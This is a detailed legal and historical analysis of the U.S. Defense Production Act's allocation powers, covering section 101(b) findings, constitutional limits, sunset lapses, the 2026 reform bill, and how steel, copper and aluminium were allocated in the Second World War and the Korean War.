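Section 101(b) is the main restriction on Title I. Congress added it in 1952 and gave it its present purpose in June 1953, as the Korean War was ending. According to the notes in the U.S. Code, the government kept its priority and allocation powers for defence production but generally gave up using them in the civilian market, except when defence demand and shortages would otherwise cause appreciable hardship there.

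The restriction applies when the President uses the powers "to control the general distribution of any material in the civilian market". Each part of that phrase matters:

- The powers include priorities as well as allocations. In principle, officials could trigger the restriction with ratings alone, if they used them to decide who got a material across the market.
- "Control" implies that the government decides where the goods go. A side effect on civilian supply is probably not enough, or any large rated order would require a finding.
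- "General distribution" points to the market as a whole, not to the deliveries of one firm.
- "Material" leaves out the services and facilities that section 101(a) also covers.
- "In the civilian market" leaves out decisions about how to share a supply among defence programmes.

If the restriction applies, the President must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defence. A metal that is essential to jet engines but plentiful would not meet this test, nor would a scarce metal that matters little to defence.

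He must also find that defence needs "cannot otherwise be met" without disrupting the material's normal distribution in the civilian market enough to cause appreciable hardship. The word "otherwise" calls for a comparison with what would happen if the government relied on ordinary purchases and priority orders.

The comparison depends largely on the size of defence demand. Suppose mills produce 1,000 tonnes of an alloy a month and the armed forces need 20. Rated orders would take 2% of the supply, and most civilian buyers would hardly notice. The President could not easily make the finding, even if the alloy were scarce and essential. Now suppose the armed forces need 400 tonnes and place all their orders with the two mills that make the best grade. This would support the finding, because those mills' customers, including makers of surgical implants, might get nothing while the other mills'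 customers got everything they ordered.

Civilian buyers as a group would have 600 tonnes with or without control of the market. Control could spread the loss among them and protect the most important uses, but it could not remove the loss. Section 101(b) does not require the President to find that control would remove the loss, or to show that the proposed control is the mildest available.

The section also sets no time limit on the control and does not require a report to Congress. Agency rules add some procedure. The Commerce Department's rule, *Controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market* in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a written finding by the Secretary. A parallel Energy Department rule, which the legal website LegalFix reproduces, requires the Secretary of Energy to send the finding to the President through the national security adviser, and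 the control cannot begin until the President approves it.

### How the energy power differs

Section 101(c) lets the President require priority or allocation of materials, services and facilities to "maximize domestic energy supplies", but he must first make two findings specific to this power. The first is that the materials, services and facilities are scarce, critical and essential to producing, refining, transporting or conserving energy, or to building or maintaining energy facilities. The second is that he cannot reasonably achieve the energy purpose without using the power.

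Section 101(c) is stricter than section 101(b) in that it requires the findings even for a single rated order, such as an order for pipe for one gas line. Under section 101(a), the same order would need no scarcity finding, because it would not control a market.

Section 101(c) is looser in other respects. The President does not have to connect the order to defence or weigh hardship in the civilian market. The subsection also applies "notwithstanding any other provision of this Act", so the scarcity finding in section 101(b) is probably not required. These differences mattered more in 1975, when atomic energy was the only kind of energy that the definition of national defence covered. The definition now includes energy production in general, so officials can often choose between the two powers.

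The subsection has also contained a drafting error since 1991, when Congress renumbered the paragraphs. It still refers to findings in paragraph (3), but they are now in paragraph (2). A court would almost certainly correct the reference, since paragraph (3) contains no findings.

### One firm, a whole market and a service

Suppose ten mills each make a tenth of the country's steel plate, and Commerce requires one of them to reserve 20% of its output for rated orders. The requirement reserves 2% of the country's output and does not apply to the other nine mills, so it does not control general distribution and needs no scarcity finding.

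However, officials are supposed to spread the burden among suppliers under Commerce's own fairness rule, so they would more likely order all ten mills to reserve 2% of their plate. The amount of steel is the same, but the order now reaches the whole industry. A court would probably not call that control, since 98% of the plate is still left to the market. It probably would if the share rose to 60%, but the statute sets no percentage at which an order becomes control.

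A single firm can also supply most of a market. An order dividing the output of the only American producer of elemental phosphorus would apply to one company but govern all domestic production. Importers could still sell to whomever they liked, so the producer's customers could argue that the order controlled one firm and not the market. Officials who wanted the order to survive a lawsuit would be wise to get the finding first.

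A whole market is an easier case. If Commerce divided all copper among cars, housing, power cables and ammunition, it would be controlling the general distribution of a material, so the President would have to make the finding. He would also need a defence reason. A shortage of copper for carmakers after a mine collapse would not be enough, however severe, unless a programme within the wide definition of national defence also needed copper.

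Section 101(b) is difficult to apply to services because it restricts only the control of a "material". Suppose the Transportation Department wanted to divide the country's refrigerated trucking among military food, vaccines and supermarkets. Section 101(a) would cover this trucking because the Act defines services to include the movement of people and property by every mode of civil transportation. On a plain reading, the President could therefore divide up an entire trucking market without a scarcity finding.

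The history supports that reading. In August 1991 Congress added services to the allocation power in section 101(a). The same section of the amending act rewrote the energy findings to cover "materials, services, and facilities" but left section 101(b) unchanged. Courts usually assume that such a difference is deliberate, and it is hard to call this one an oversight when the drafters amended the subsections on either side.

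Two arguments support requiring a finding for services as well. The first is that the Act's definition of materials includes services ancillary to their use, so a finding might be necessary for a service tied to a product, such as maintaining a particular machine. The definition probably does not cover trucking in general, because trucking is a service in its own right. The second is that Congress intended in 1953 to keep the government out of the civilian market, and it would be strange to protect buyers of steel from control but not buyers of transport. This argument is better, but a court would have to add a word to the statute to accept it.

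### Constitutional limits

The Constitution can restrict a President even when he follows the statute, and a President who acts without a statute has much less power. In April 1952, with a strike about to close the steel mills during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary to seize the mills and keep them running. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that Truman had no power to order the seizure, because neither the Constitution nor any act of Congress authorised it.

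The Defense Production Act then contained a requisition power, but the government had not used it. Its lawyers described the procedure as "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. In 1947, Congress had considered a general power to seize plants in labour disputes and decided against it.

Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion has been more influential than the opinion of the Court. He reasoned that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action conflicts with what Congress wants. An allocation order that complies with Title I falls in the strongest category. An order that controls a civilian market without the scarcity finding would fall in the weakest, because Congress has forbidden it. A president who seized a factory today would also be in a weaker position than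 Truman was, since the Act's requisition power expired in 1953.

Under the Fifth Amendment, the government must pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use, including by requisition. It may not have to pay when it only orders how a firm uses or sells its property. The case closest to an allocation order is *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958). In 1942 the War Production Board had ordered nonessential gold mines to shut, hoping that their miners would move to copper and other metals the war effort needed. The Supreme Court held that this was not a taking, because the government had neither occupied the mines nor used them.

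Customers have fared no better. During the First World War, the government requisitioned a steel company's entire production for 1918. Omnia Commercial, which had a contract to buy steel plate from the company below the market price, lost its supply. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the Supreme Court held that the government owed Omnia nothing because it had taken the steel but only frustrated the contract. Because section 707 also gives the supplier immunity, a customer whose goods go to someone else has very little hope of recovering its loss.

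*Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) is the best precedent for a firm claiming that an allocation order has taken its property. A federal marketing programme required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop, 47% in one year, to a reserve that the government controlled. The Court held that this was a taking, even though growers kept an interest in whatever the reserve earned. A set-aside under the DPAS resembles the raisin reserve, but the firm keeps its goods and sells them at its ordinary price when a rated order arrives, so its claim would probably fail. If officials made the firm deliver goods to a public stockpile without payment, *Horne* would apply directly.

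The remaining constitutional argument rests on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before they accept that the executive holds a power of vast economic and political significance. In February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Supreme Court struck down tariffs that President Trump had imposed under a 1977 emergency powers act. The act let him "regulate" importation but did not mention tariffs, and no earlier president had used it to impose them. Of the six justices who agreed on the result, only Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett relied on the major questions doctrine. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough.

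No majority therefore applied the doctrine to emergency powers, but the ruling does not exempt those powers either. The three justices who relied on the doctrine saw no exception for emergencies or foreign affairs. The three dissenters objected to using it in a dispute over foreign trade, but all three had joined *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court's leading decision on the doctrine in a domestic case. An allocation order that divides goods among American buyers looks more domestic than a tariff, although the government would stress its connection to defence.

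Title I would fare better under this test than the 1977 act did. Congress expressly authorised the President to allocate materials and facilities in 1950, and the Truman administration used that power to divide metals across the whole economy. The text and history would both support a president who did the same with steel today. The doctrine is a greater obstacle to a president who uses allocation for some other purpose. Section 101(a) lets him allocate "upon such conditions" as he thinks appropriate, and he might try to require a firm to change its wages, ownership or environmental practices in order to receive supplies. The text does not clearly authorise that, and the long disuse of the power would count against a novel claim.

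### The sunset clause

Title I also expires unless Congress renews it. The Congressional Research Service counts at least 53 reauthorisations since 1950 and at least two lapses in the past 40 years. The earlier lapse ran from October 1990 to August 1991 and covered the whole Gulf War. In January 1991, President George H. W. Bush filled part of the gap with an executive order under other laws, including the Selective Service Act, which gives the government priority for its military orders. Those laws do not replace the general allocation power.

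When Congress renewed the Act in August 1991, it back-dated the renewal to 20 October 1990. It also back-dated the 1992 amendments, enacted in late October, to 1 March, which suggests that the Act lapsed again that year. Back-dating can clarify the legal status of contracts and orders, but the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws, so a firm that ignored an order during a lapse could not later be convicted for it.

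Congress then renewed the Act for long periods, the last of which ended on 30 September 2025. It did not renew the Act in time during a dispute over government funding, and the Act lapsed for about six weeks. A funding law in November revived it until 30 January 2026. The annual defence authorisation act, passed in December, extended it to 30 September 2026.

The next extension was for less than three months. The Senate Appropriations Committee's stopgap text set the new expiry date as 11 December 2026, and the House took up the bill on 1 September (Congressional Record, 2026). The stopgap was in force by 2 November, when DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that it was keeping a cybersecurity law in effect until 11 December. No later extension appears to have become law by 5 December, six days before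 the Act is due to expire.

The Congressional Research Service lists four sections that do not expire under the sunset clause, and the statute's wording preserves some other powers, at least in part.

| Provision | What it does | When the Act expires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Section 104 | Rules out wage and price controls without a joint resolution; restricts orders for chemical and biological warfare work | Continues |
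| Section 707 | Protects suppliers that obey orders | Continues |
| Section 708 | Allows voluntary agreements between firms, with antitrust protection | Continues |
| Section 721 | Allows the government to review foreign investment in American companies | Continues |
| Section 705 | Lets the President demand information from firms | Continues for two years, by its own terms |
| Section 706(b) | Lets courts hear cases about violations | Cases over earlier violations continue |
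| Section 101(c) | Priority and allocation for energy | Continues under the 1975 law, perhaps only in its original form |

In 1975 Congress provided that the Act's expiry would not affect the President's energy power under section 101(c), as it stood then, unless a later law expressly said otherwise. This rule is easy to miss because it is not in the sunset clause. The 1975 version of the power covered only "supplies of materials and equipment", and Congress did not add services until 1991. During a lapse, a president could probably still allocate drilling pipe but would have trouble allocating the services of a drilling crew.

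A lapse is probably worse for allocation orders than for ratings, because existing rated contracts continue but an allocation order may not involve a contract. If Commerce told a mill in November to hold capacity free until March, the mill would have a strong argument that the duty ended with the Act on 11 December. Short extensions cause some of the same trouble even without a lapse, because firms know that an order may outlast the power under which it was issued. But they also give Congress more time to consider changes to the Act, as the Congressional Research Service points out.

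### The proposed emergency condition

The main proposal for such changes is H.R. 7688, which Representative Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, introduced in February 2026 with members of both parties. The House Financial Services Committee approved it by 41 votes to none in April. It would renew the Act until 30 September 2031. As of mid-August, nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate. By then, Davidson had also proposed attaching the measure to the annual defence authorisation bill, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026).

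The U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) would let the President control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only to address a national emergency he has declared, a natural disaster he has declared under the Stafford Act, or a public health emergency determined by the health secretary. The Congressional Research Service describes this condition as applying to all of Title I, but the bill adds it only to section 101(b), alongside the scarcity finding. The Pentagon could therefore go on rating its contracts in peacetime, and Commerce could still issue an allocation order to a single firm.

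If the condition covered all of Title I, each of the Pentagon's several hundred thousand ratings a year would have to address a declared emergency. A committee is unlikely to have approved that without a dissenting vote, and the bill's wording does not require that reading.

The bill would also change Title I more broadly. It would delete "or appropriate" from section 101(a), so that the President would have to deem an order necessary. Because "deem" leaves that judgment largely to him, the deletion would probably change government lawyers' advice more than judges' decisions. The bill would raise the maximum fine from $10,000 to $100,000. It would also remove the words that let the energy power override the rest of the Act, giving opponents a good argument that the scarcity finding and the new emergency condition apply to energy as well.

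Parts of the bill would make the powers easier to use. Agencies could waive their own regulations to buy critical technologies and minerals faster, and the definition of national defence would put more emphasis on public health.

There is a good case for requiring the President to declare an emergency first. Dividing a civilian market is among the most intrusive things a government can do to an economy, and at present the President can do it on his own finding, for as long as he likes. A declaration would at least make him state publicly what the emergency was. The powers would then have to "address" that emergency, and a court could check that connection more easily than it could review a judgement about defence needs.

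Supporters of the present law can answer that the government should deal with shortages early. Suppose a president expected a war within six months and wanted to divide the supply of an explosive ingredient between shells and mining. Under the bill he would have to declare an emergency first, which could alarm the markets, encourage hoarding and alert the enemy. He might hesitate, and the delay could lose more shells than allocation would later recover.

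That risk is real but probably small, because a president can declare a national emergency with a signature. Dozens of such emergencies are in force, the oldest dating from the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979. Their number also weakens the case for the condition, since a president who wanted to control a market in ordinary times could often cite an existing one.

The bill's time limit would probably restrain the President more. Control of a civilian market could last no more than a year, plus one extension of up to 180 days if the President personally reported to Congress that defence needs required it. The bill does not specify whether he could end a control and then start it again. Both the time limit and the emergency condition would apply only to a "material", so a president could still allocate the country's refrigerated trucking without declaring an emergency.

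## How steel, copper and aluminium were divided in the Second World War and the Korean War

American officials divided the country's steel, copper and aluminium among competing uses twice, from 1943 to 1945 and from 1951 to 1953. Both times they tried looser controls first. The looser controls in the Second World War were priority ratings, which broke down in the spring of 1942.

Officials in the Second World War had one precedent, the War Industries Board, which settled priorities among the government's competing war orders in 1917 and 1918 under Bernard Baruch. A lack of data on requirements and resources always hindered the board, according to the U.S. Army, and also troubled its successors.

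### How priority ratings lost their meaning

The government began to give special military orders priority in the summer of 1940. It rated orders A, B or C, with ten grades in each, and a factory had to finish its A-1 orders before its A-2 orders. *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) describes why so many orders were rated A-1. An official who gave every contract an A-1 rating could not be blamed if one ran late. Contractors could also rate their own purchases, and they too tended to choose A-1. In November 1941 officials split A-1 into ten grades, from A-1-a to A-1-j, and they later added AA and AAA above those.

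According to *Defensive War*, part of the Bureau of the Budget's official history of the wartime administration, Congress appropriated almost $100 billion for the war within six months of Pearl Harbor, and the armed services and other buying agencies placed more than $100 billion of contracts in the first half of 1942. That was more than the whole economy had produced in its best previous year. Most of the contracts carried high ratings, and a contractor could extend its rating, which officials called a "hunting license", to any material it thought it needed, in any quantity.

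The War Production Board, which took charge of industrial mobilisation in January 1942, already had a committee that divided the main materials among agencies every quarter. But the officers who issued ratings did not keep within those amounts, and the ratings had no expiry date. Donald Nelson, the former Sears executive who ran the Board, had the authority to take over military buying but left it with the services because he thought a change would slow production. He also let the Army-Navy Munitions Board go on rating military orders, so the services both placed the orders and decided how urgent they were.

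Firms that did not automatically get a rating had to apply for one, and in June 1942 Washington received as many as 130,000 applications a week. Merchant shipbuilders took steel from the Navy, and the Navy took aluminium from aircraft makers. Inspectors found that some shipyards held steel they could not use for 18 months, while builders of escort vessels urgently needed it. During the summer and autumn, scores of production lines stopped briefly because they lacked materials or parts, according to *Full Tide of War*, a later part of the same history.

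Better ratings could not have solved all of this, because the services had ordered more than the country could make. In January 1942 their programmes for the year came to about $60 billion, against an estimated capacity of $40 billion. Industry produced about 10% more than the estimate, which was still far less than the programmes required. In October the Board's planners reported that the programmes for 1943 came to $115 billion, which they considered impossible. The services cut their plans only under pressure. The Army's supply programme for 1942 fell from $62 billion in February to $31 billion by November.

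### Why the Production Requirements Plan did not cure it

The Board's first remedy was the Production Requirements Plan, under which each manufacturer reported directly to Washington. A firm listed its products and their ratings, its orders, its stocks of critical materials and the quantities it expected to need. Officials added up the reports, compared the totals with supply, and authorised each plant to buy set amounts of steel, copper and other materials over the next three months.

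The plan had advantages over ratings. Officials could see a plant's stocks before giving it more metal, and the reports uncovered large surpluses. They could also match a plant's supply of one metal to its supply of another. If a plant had enough copper for only 800 motors, they would not give it steel for 1,000.

Critics of the plan, including the Army, thought it was too demanding for both firms and officials. Many manufacturers did not know which of their metals went into which rated products. Makers of bolts or bearings seldom knew where their goods were used. A firm whose report went missing could lose its metal even if it made an essential part for a bombsight. The plan also divided supply according to orders that firms already held, so it adapted poorly when military needs changed.

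Supporters answered that firms would learn, and that a reserve of materials would cover mistakes. In June 1942 Nelson ordered metal-using industries, about 30,000 plants, to use the plan from the third quarter. According to *Full Tide of War*, it became compulsory only in October, for about 10,000 larger contractors, so its reach was probably narrower than the order suggests. The staff was too small for the work, and some of the Board's own officials opposed the plan. By November *Time* magazine was reporting that the plan had been strangled "in its own red tape".

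### From a bill of materials to a steel mill

In September 1942 Nelson put Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker who had chaired the Army-Navy Munitions Board, in charge of materials. Eberstadt combined several proposals into the Controlled Materials Plan, which the War Production Board announced on 2 November. A War Production Board committee had returned from England recommending the British system of steel allocation. A group of car industry engineers wanted to give each main contractor warrants for its materials, and the services wanted a fixed percentage of each metal to distribute as they chose. The plan began partial operation in April 1943 and became compulsory in July.

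The plan started with a bill of materials, a list of the metal needed to make one finished item. The War Production Board's *Controlled Materials Plan* (1942) required contractors to report gross weight, meaning the metal as it left the mill, including what would become scrap or fail inspection. If asked, they also reported the lead time, the time between delivery of the metal and acceptance of the finished product. A tank due in December might need its steel in August, so the steel would count against the third quarter's supply.

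Each claimant agency multiplied these weights by the number of items it planned to buy and sent the totals to the Board. There were seven agencies at first, including the War and Navy Departments, the Maritime Commission and the Office of Civilian Supply. By August 1943 there were fourteen, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (1943). The Board's Requirements Committee, on which the agencies sat, compared their requests with expected supply and divided the metal for the coming quarter. The agencies argued their cases, but the chairman, a Board official, decided.

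An allotment was the amount of metal an agency could receive in a given period. The agency had to fit its programmes within that amount, then divide it among its main contractors, who passed shares to their subcontractors. Each share carried an allotment number, which worked like a ration ticket and identified the programme and the month.

Suppose the Maritime Commission asks for 1,000,000 tons of carbon steel for a quarter and the committee allots it 850,000. One shipyard had planned ten cargo ships at 3,400 tons each. The Commission tells this yard to build nine and allots it 30,600 tons, because cutting every yard by 15% might leave many unfinished hulls. The yard passes 2,600 tons of its allotment to a subcontractor that builds deckhouses to the yard's drawings, and orders the other 28,000 tons from a steel mill. Both firms write the allotment number on their orders. The mill has to fill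 those orders and report its shipments to the Board.

The yard could have put an A-1 rating on orders for any tonnage, but its allotment limited it to 30,600 tons, including any it gave to the subcontractor. Misusing the system was a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

Some goods did not fit this chain. A maker of electric motors or pipe fittings sold to hundreds of customers working for different agencies, and would have had to collect an allotment of a few pounds of steel from each. The Board put such goods on a list of "Class B" products and allotted metal directly to their makers. The shipyard's bill of materials left out the steel inside its motors, so nobody counted it twice.

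Eberstadt's plan was therefore much less centralised than the Production Requirements Plan. Officials in Washington decided how much steel the Maritime Commission got, but the Commission divided it among shipyards, and the yards dealt with their suppliers. Landon-Lane and Rockoff call this a retreat from attempts to manage production in detail. The plan left detailed choices to people who knew the products, but it also gave the military more power over those choices.

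### Why three metals were enough, and where they were not

The Board's annual report, *War Production in 1944*, describes steel, copper and aluminium as "common denominators". Almost every weapon, vehicle, machine and large building needed at least one of them. They also came from fairly few mills, which were much easier to watch than the tens of thousands of firms that used the metal.

Controlling these metals indirectly controlled demand for other resources. An agency with steel for nine ships had little use for a tenth set of engines or the workers to build a tenth hull. Officials hoped that when an agency cut its programme to fit its supply of metal, it would also need less of everything else.

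This worked less well for components such as valves, bearings, pumps and turbines. There could be enough steel for a quarter's ships but too few valves to finish them. Firms still bought components under priority ratings, and a manufacturer with too many orders of equal rank filled them in the order they arrived. The Navy might then get electrical equipment for a ship it would not launch for another year, while the Army waited for equipment it needed at once.

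By the autumn of 1942 the Board was scheduling the production of some scarce components, such as machine tools and compressors. In February 1943 it issued a general order that set common rules for this scheduling and extended it to more components. For the most critical ones, a buyer needed the Board's approval to place an order, and the Board could choose the factory. In June it added a scheme that traced components through the chain of contracts to the finished ship or tank, and in September it made the scheme compulsory. The Board had enough staff to trace three metals through industry, but tracing thousands of kinds of parts took so much paperwork that the scheme was unworkable, and the Board had to simplify it five months later.

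Tyres were a similar problem. The Army could predict how many replacement tyres it would need and order them early. Truck manufacturers did not know as far ahead how many trucks the Army would want, so their tyre orders went to the back of the queue, even though the tyres were for the Army's new trucks. In 1944 the Board divided tyre production by size and made manufacturers set aside fixed shares of capacity for new vehicles and for military replacements. It also introduced separate allocation schemes for lumber, wood pulp and cotton cloth, because allocating steel could not control the production of goods such as tents.

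### What the agencies asked for and what they got

Landon-Lane and Rockoff give these figures from the Board's reports for the last quarter of 1943, the plan's second compulsory quarter. Steel is in millions of short tons (2,000 pounds, or about 907 kilograms, each) and the other metals are in millions of pounds.

| Metal | Estimated supply | Agencies' requests | Allotted to agencies | Passed on to main contractors |
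| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carbon steel | 15.38 | 19.60 | 16.70 | 15.89 |
| Alloy steel | 2.41 | 2.94 | 2.61 | 2.42 |
| Copper | 345 | 450 | 364 | 331 |
| Copper alloys | 1,819 | 2,175 | 1,896 | 1,823 |
| Aluminium | 782 | 803 | 728 | 686 |

The agencies asked for 27% more carbon steel and 31% more copper than was available. Some of the excess was real need and some was bargaining, since an agency that expected a cut had good reason to ask for more than it needed. The committee gave them about 85% of the carbon steel they requested. Aluminium was already close to plentiful, and the committee allotted less than the expected supply.

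For the other metals, the committee allotted more than the mills were likely to produce. Landon-Lane and Rockoff find this puzzling and mention a suggestion in the Board's records that it was meant to keep pressure on the mills. *War Production in 1944* gives a simpler reason. Some allotments always went unused, so the committee deliberately gave out too much. A factory might lack the workers to use its steel, or the services might change a design after the allotment had gone out. In the table, the agencies passed on only 95% of their carbon steel, which brought the total to within about 3% of supply. More went unused further down the chain.

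By 1944 the committee had enough experience to estimate these losses, but it still had to revise its plans constantly. In the first quarter, steel plate was so short that the Board imposed a special quota on the Army, Navy and Maritime Commission. In the second quarter, after cuts in military programmes, the Board met all military requirements and nearly all civilian ones. In September the services returned more than 300,000 tons of steel they no longer wanted, and the Board created a reserve for civilian goods. Then the fighting in Europe used far more ammunition and equipment than planners had expected. Little of the reserve had gone to civilian production by 7 December, when the Board ordered most civilian production to stay at the level it had authorised for that quarter.

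In 1944, the military agencies received about 55% of the carbon steel and 78% of the aluminium. Adding exports, which went mostly to allies, brings these shares to about 65% and 92%. The Office of Civilian Requirements, which represented household consumers, got less than 1.5% of the carbon steel, or between 185,000 and 242,000 tons a quarter. This figure somewhat understates the civilian share, because railways, farms, oil companies and power stations got steel through other agencies.

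Allocation required a lot of paperwork, most of it for a small share of the metal. In late 1943, 15% of the applications for steel accounted for 90% of the tonnage. In 1944 the Board simplified the rules for small users and cut the number of applications from 210,000 a year to 120,000, half of which its field offices handled.

Agencies could also mislead the Board. The office that divided aluminium among aircraft makers kept a "double set of books", according to a study by three historians of the controls, quoted by Landon-Lane and Rockoff. It overstated its need for certain aluminium shapes, and when the Board gave it less than it asked for, it did not cut aircraft production as the plan required. Its reported needs matched actual production only after two quarters. The Board could check an agency's total against its bills of materials, but the agency and its contractors had written them.

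### Whether the plan raised output

For decades most historians gave the Controlled Materials Plan much of the credit for American wartime production. The journalist Eliot Janeway wrote in 1951 that it had "flooded the fighting fronts with firepower". He pointed out that munitions production rose from a little over $30 billion in 1942, before the plan, to nearly $60 billion in 1943. The Army's official history compared the plan's launch to D-Day. A few writers were less impressed, including the economist Seymour Harris, who thought as early as 1945 that the plan's supporters had oversold it.

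Landon-Lane and Rockoff tested the claim with monthly figures, and the timing seriously weakens Janeway's argument. When the plan became compulsory in July 1943, munitions production had already reached 86% of its wartime peak. Copper production had peaked in June. Aluminium production peaked in October and steel the following March. Both then fell because orders fell, not because the mills had reached their limits. Most of the growth between 1942 and 1943 therefore came before the plan could have had much effect.

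They also looked for dates when output growth changed, both in total munitions and in separate series such as aircraft, ships and guns. Growth sped up in most series in January 1942, just after Pearl Harbor, and slowed in late 1943 or 1944. Only ammunition growth sped up again in between, in February 1943, two months before the plan's trial period. They then compared monthly growth before and after the plan began, allowing for the number of unemployed workers still available. The plan's estimated effect was positive for every series except aircraft, but none of the estimates was statistically significant.

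The plan's effects are easier to examine in shipbuilding, because the Maritime Commission kept detailed records and used a great deal of carbon steel, probably the scarcest of the controlled metals. Output per hour of labour in its yards rose about 12% between July 1943 and the peak a few months later. Landon-Lane and Rockoff treat this as the most the plan could have contributed and think its actual contribution was much smaller, since workers were also getting faster as they built the same ship repeatedly. The yards' steel stocks fell to their lowest point in August 1943, as one would expect if the plan discouraged hoarding, but they had started to fall before July, and the yards soon rebuilt them.

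On timing, the plan's defenders could reply that firms changed their behaviour when the Board announced the plan in November 1942. Landon-Lane and Rockoff doubt this, because the Board's previous plans had failed and a firm that expected rationing in eight months had good reason to hoard. Defenders could also reply that the plan prevented a collapse in late 1943. That is harder to test, but a factory that already has its workers, machines and suppliers can usually keep producing as long as it has orders.

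Total output is also an incomplete test, because allocation was partly meant to get the right goods made. A munitions index can rise just as fast when factories make tanks that nobody can ship. The historian Alan Milward suggested that landing craft would have run short of steel without the plan, but the separate series don't settle this because they combine landing craft with other ships. For most series, the statistical test also stops when production peaked in late 1943, so it includes only a few months of the plan's operation and could easily miss a modest benefit.

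In another explanation for the boom, Landon-Lane and Rockoff argue that firms rushed into war work because it was profitable, as miners had rushed to California in 1849. Corporate profits after tax rose about 40% between 1939 and 1942. Alcoa, the main aluminium producer, had been slow to expand until government contracts offered it good profits at little risk, and its output then tripled in two years. This explains well why the country had so much aluminium by late 1943. It explains less about 1942, when profits were already high and production lines were stopping because the metal and parts they needed had gone elsewhere.

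The unused allotments fit both views. Landon-Lane and Rockoff argue that contractors would have used all their allotments if metal had been scarce, so supply and demand must have been nearly in balance without the plan. But they were in balance partly because the Board had been forcing agencies to cut their programmes. Nelson, writing after the war, thought the plan came too late in the process to control much, because agencies had already signed their contracts and manufacturers were already looking for metal.

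On this evidence, the plan did not cause the large rise in production, and accounts that rely on Janeway's annual figures are wrong about that. It probably helped keep military programmes within the supply of metal, which priority ratings had failed to do. How much difference this made is still uncertain, because we cannot know what would have happened in 1943 and 1944 without the plan.

### The Korean War version

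When the Korean War began in June 1950, the United States did not mobilise its whole economy, and officials hoped to avoid a full system of controls. The National Production Authority, a new agency in the Commerce Department, used the Defense Production Act to issue priority ratings and limit civilian use of metals. In late 1950 it ordered civilian users to cut their copper use by 15% for January and February 1951 and by 20% for March, according to Time (1950). It also cut civilian use of zinc by 20% and of nickel by 35% for the quarter. Carmakers expected to build 10% fewer cars because they had no practical substitute for copper in radiators.

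Cuts of this kind reduce demand but don't determine who gets the remaining metal, and they soon proved inadequate. Dorn (2024) finds in *Red gold*, a study of copper in the Korean War mobilisation, that their failure all but forced planners to adopt a new Controlled Materials Plan. The plan took effect in July 1951.

During the Korean War, officials copied the main features of the Second World War plan. They again controlled steel, copper and aluminium, divided them among claimant agencies each quarter, and passed allotments down through contracts. Some of the same people were involved, including Charles E. Wilson, who had run production scheduling at the War Production Board and now directed the whole mobilisation.

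Officials in the Korean War seem to have learned from the paperwork of the Second World War. According to Physics Today's *NPA Priority Aid for Labs* (1951), a research laboratory could certify its own orders for up to five tons of carbon steel, half a ton of alloy steel and 300 pounds of stainless steel a quarter. Builders could authorise small amounts of steel and copper for their own projects, and officials later raised the limits. Officials also kept a hardship reserve for small firms that made a single product, faced closure for lack of metal and could not afford to convert their plants.

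Civilian industry kept much more of its metal than in 1944, but the cuts were still deep. For the last quarter of 1951, officials had promised civilian producers 65% of the steel they had used before the Korean War. According to Time, they then reduced this to 58%, and allowed 46% for aluminium and, after a strike, 54% for copper. A firm whose product needed all three metals in fixed proportions could make no more than 46% of its former output, unless it had stocks or found a substitute.

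The magazine also reported that defence orders were not arriving fast enough to replace the civilian work firms had lost. Officials had to reserve metal before the weapons factories were ready for it, and if they reserved it too early, other factories stood partly idle. The wartime Board had faced less of this risk because its plan began when munitions factories were already running near their peak.

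By 1952 new capacity and slower military schedules were easing the shortages. The mining journal article *Trends* (1952) reported that steel companies were leading a push to abandon the plan, and that officials seemed about to relax controls but were only discussing whether to end them. The industry then lost several weeks of production to a strike after the Supreme Court ruled against Truman's seizure of the steel mills. According to a Commerce Department survey published by the Bureau of Economic Analysis, supplies of most materials were becoming adequate by November, though builders of railway freight cars still could not get enough heavy steel.

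Officials ended the plan on 30 June 1953 and replaced it with a smaller system that covered only defence needs. The U.S. Congress' *Defense Production Act Amendments of 1953* (1953) became law the same day. The amendments still described a need for "some diversion of certain materials" to defence, but they put the new limit on controlling the civilian market in section 101(b).

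## Why the allocation power fell into disuse after 1953

The system that replaced the Controlled Materials Plan in 1953 was smaller but lasted more than thirty years. The Commerce Department kept reserving part of the country's metal for defence orders, and contractors used priority ratings every day. But general allocation, in which officials decide how much of a material each civilian industry may have, nearly stopped.

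After the Korean War, the government seems to have largely stopped using the allocation power in the civilian market, but it did not stop using it altogether. *A DPA for the 21st Century* (Baker, 2021) says the executive branch appears to have used the power since the war only to designate airliners for a reserve fleet that the military can call on. However, *A Little-known Bill of Great National Significance* (Bell), a history written for the Army Heritage and Education Center, describes another use, when the government managed the supply of a scarce rocket chemical. Commerce Department officials also testified in 1967 that they were reserving four metals for defence and sending direct orders to manufacturers. Under present rules, the reserves would be set-asides and the orders probably directives, which are both types of allocation order.

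### Metal set-asides and the Vietnam War

The successor to the Controlled Materials Plan was the Defense Materials System, run by a Commerce Department agency called the Business and Defense Services Administration. Its head, Rodney Borum, explained the system to Congress in June 1967, in a hearing printed as the Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Defense Production Act Progress Report—No. 48* (1967). Metal producers had to keep a fixed share of their output available for rated orders each month or quarter. The shares in force that summer were:

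| Metal | Set-aside for defence | Measured against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steel mill products | About 6% | Industry shipments |
| Aluminium | About 13% | Expected industry shipments |
| Domestic refined copper | 29% | Average monthly production in 1965 |
| Nickel | 25% | Suppliers' monthly deliveries in early 1966 |

The copper figure is misleadingly high because it leaves out scrap and imports. With those included, the set-aside took only about 11% of the copper available in the country.

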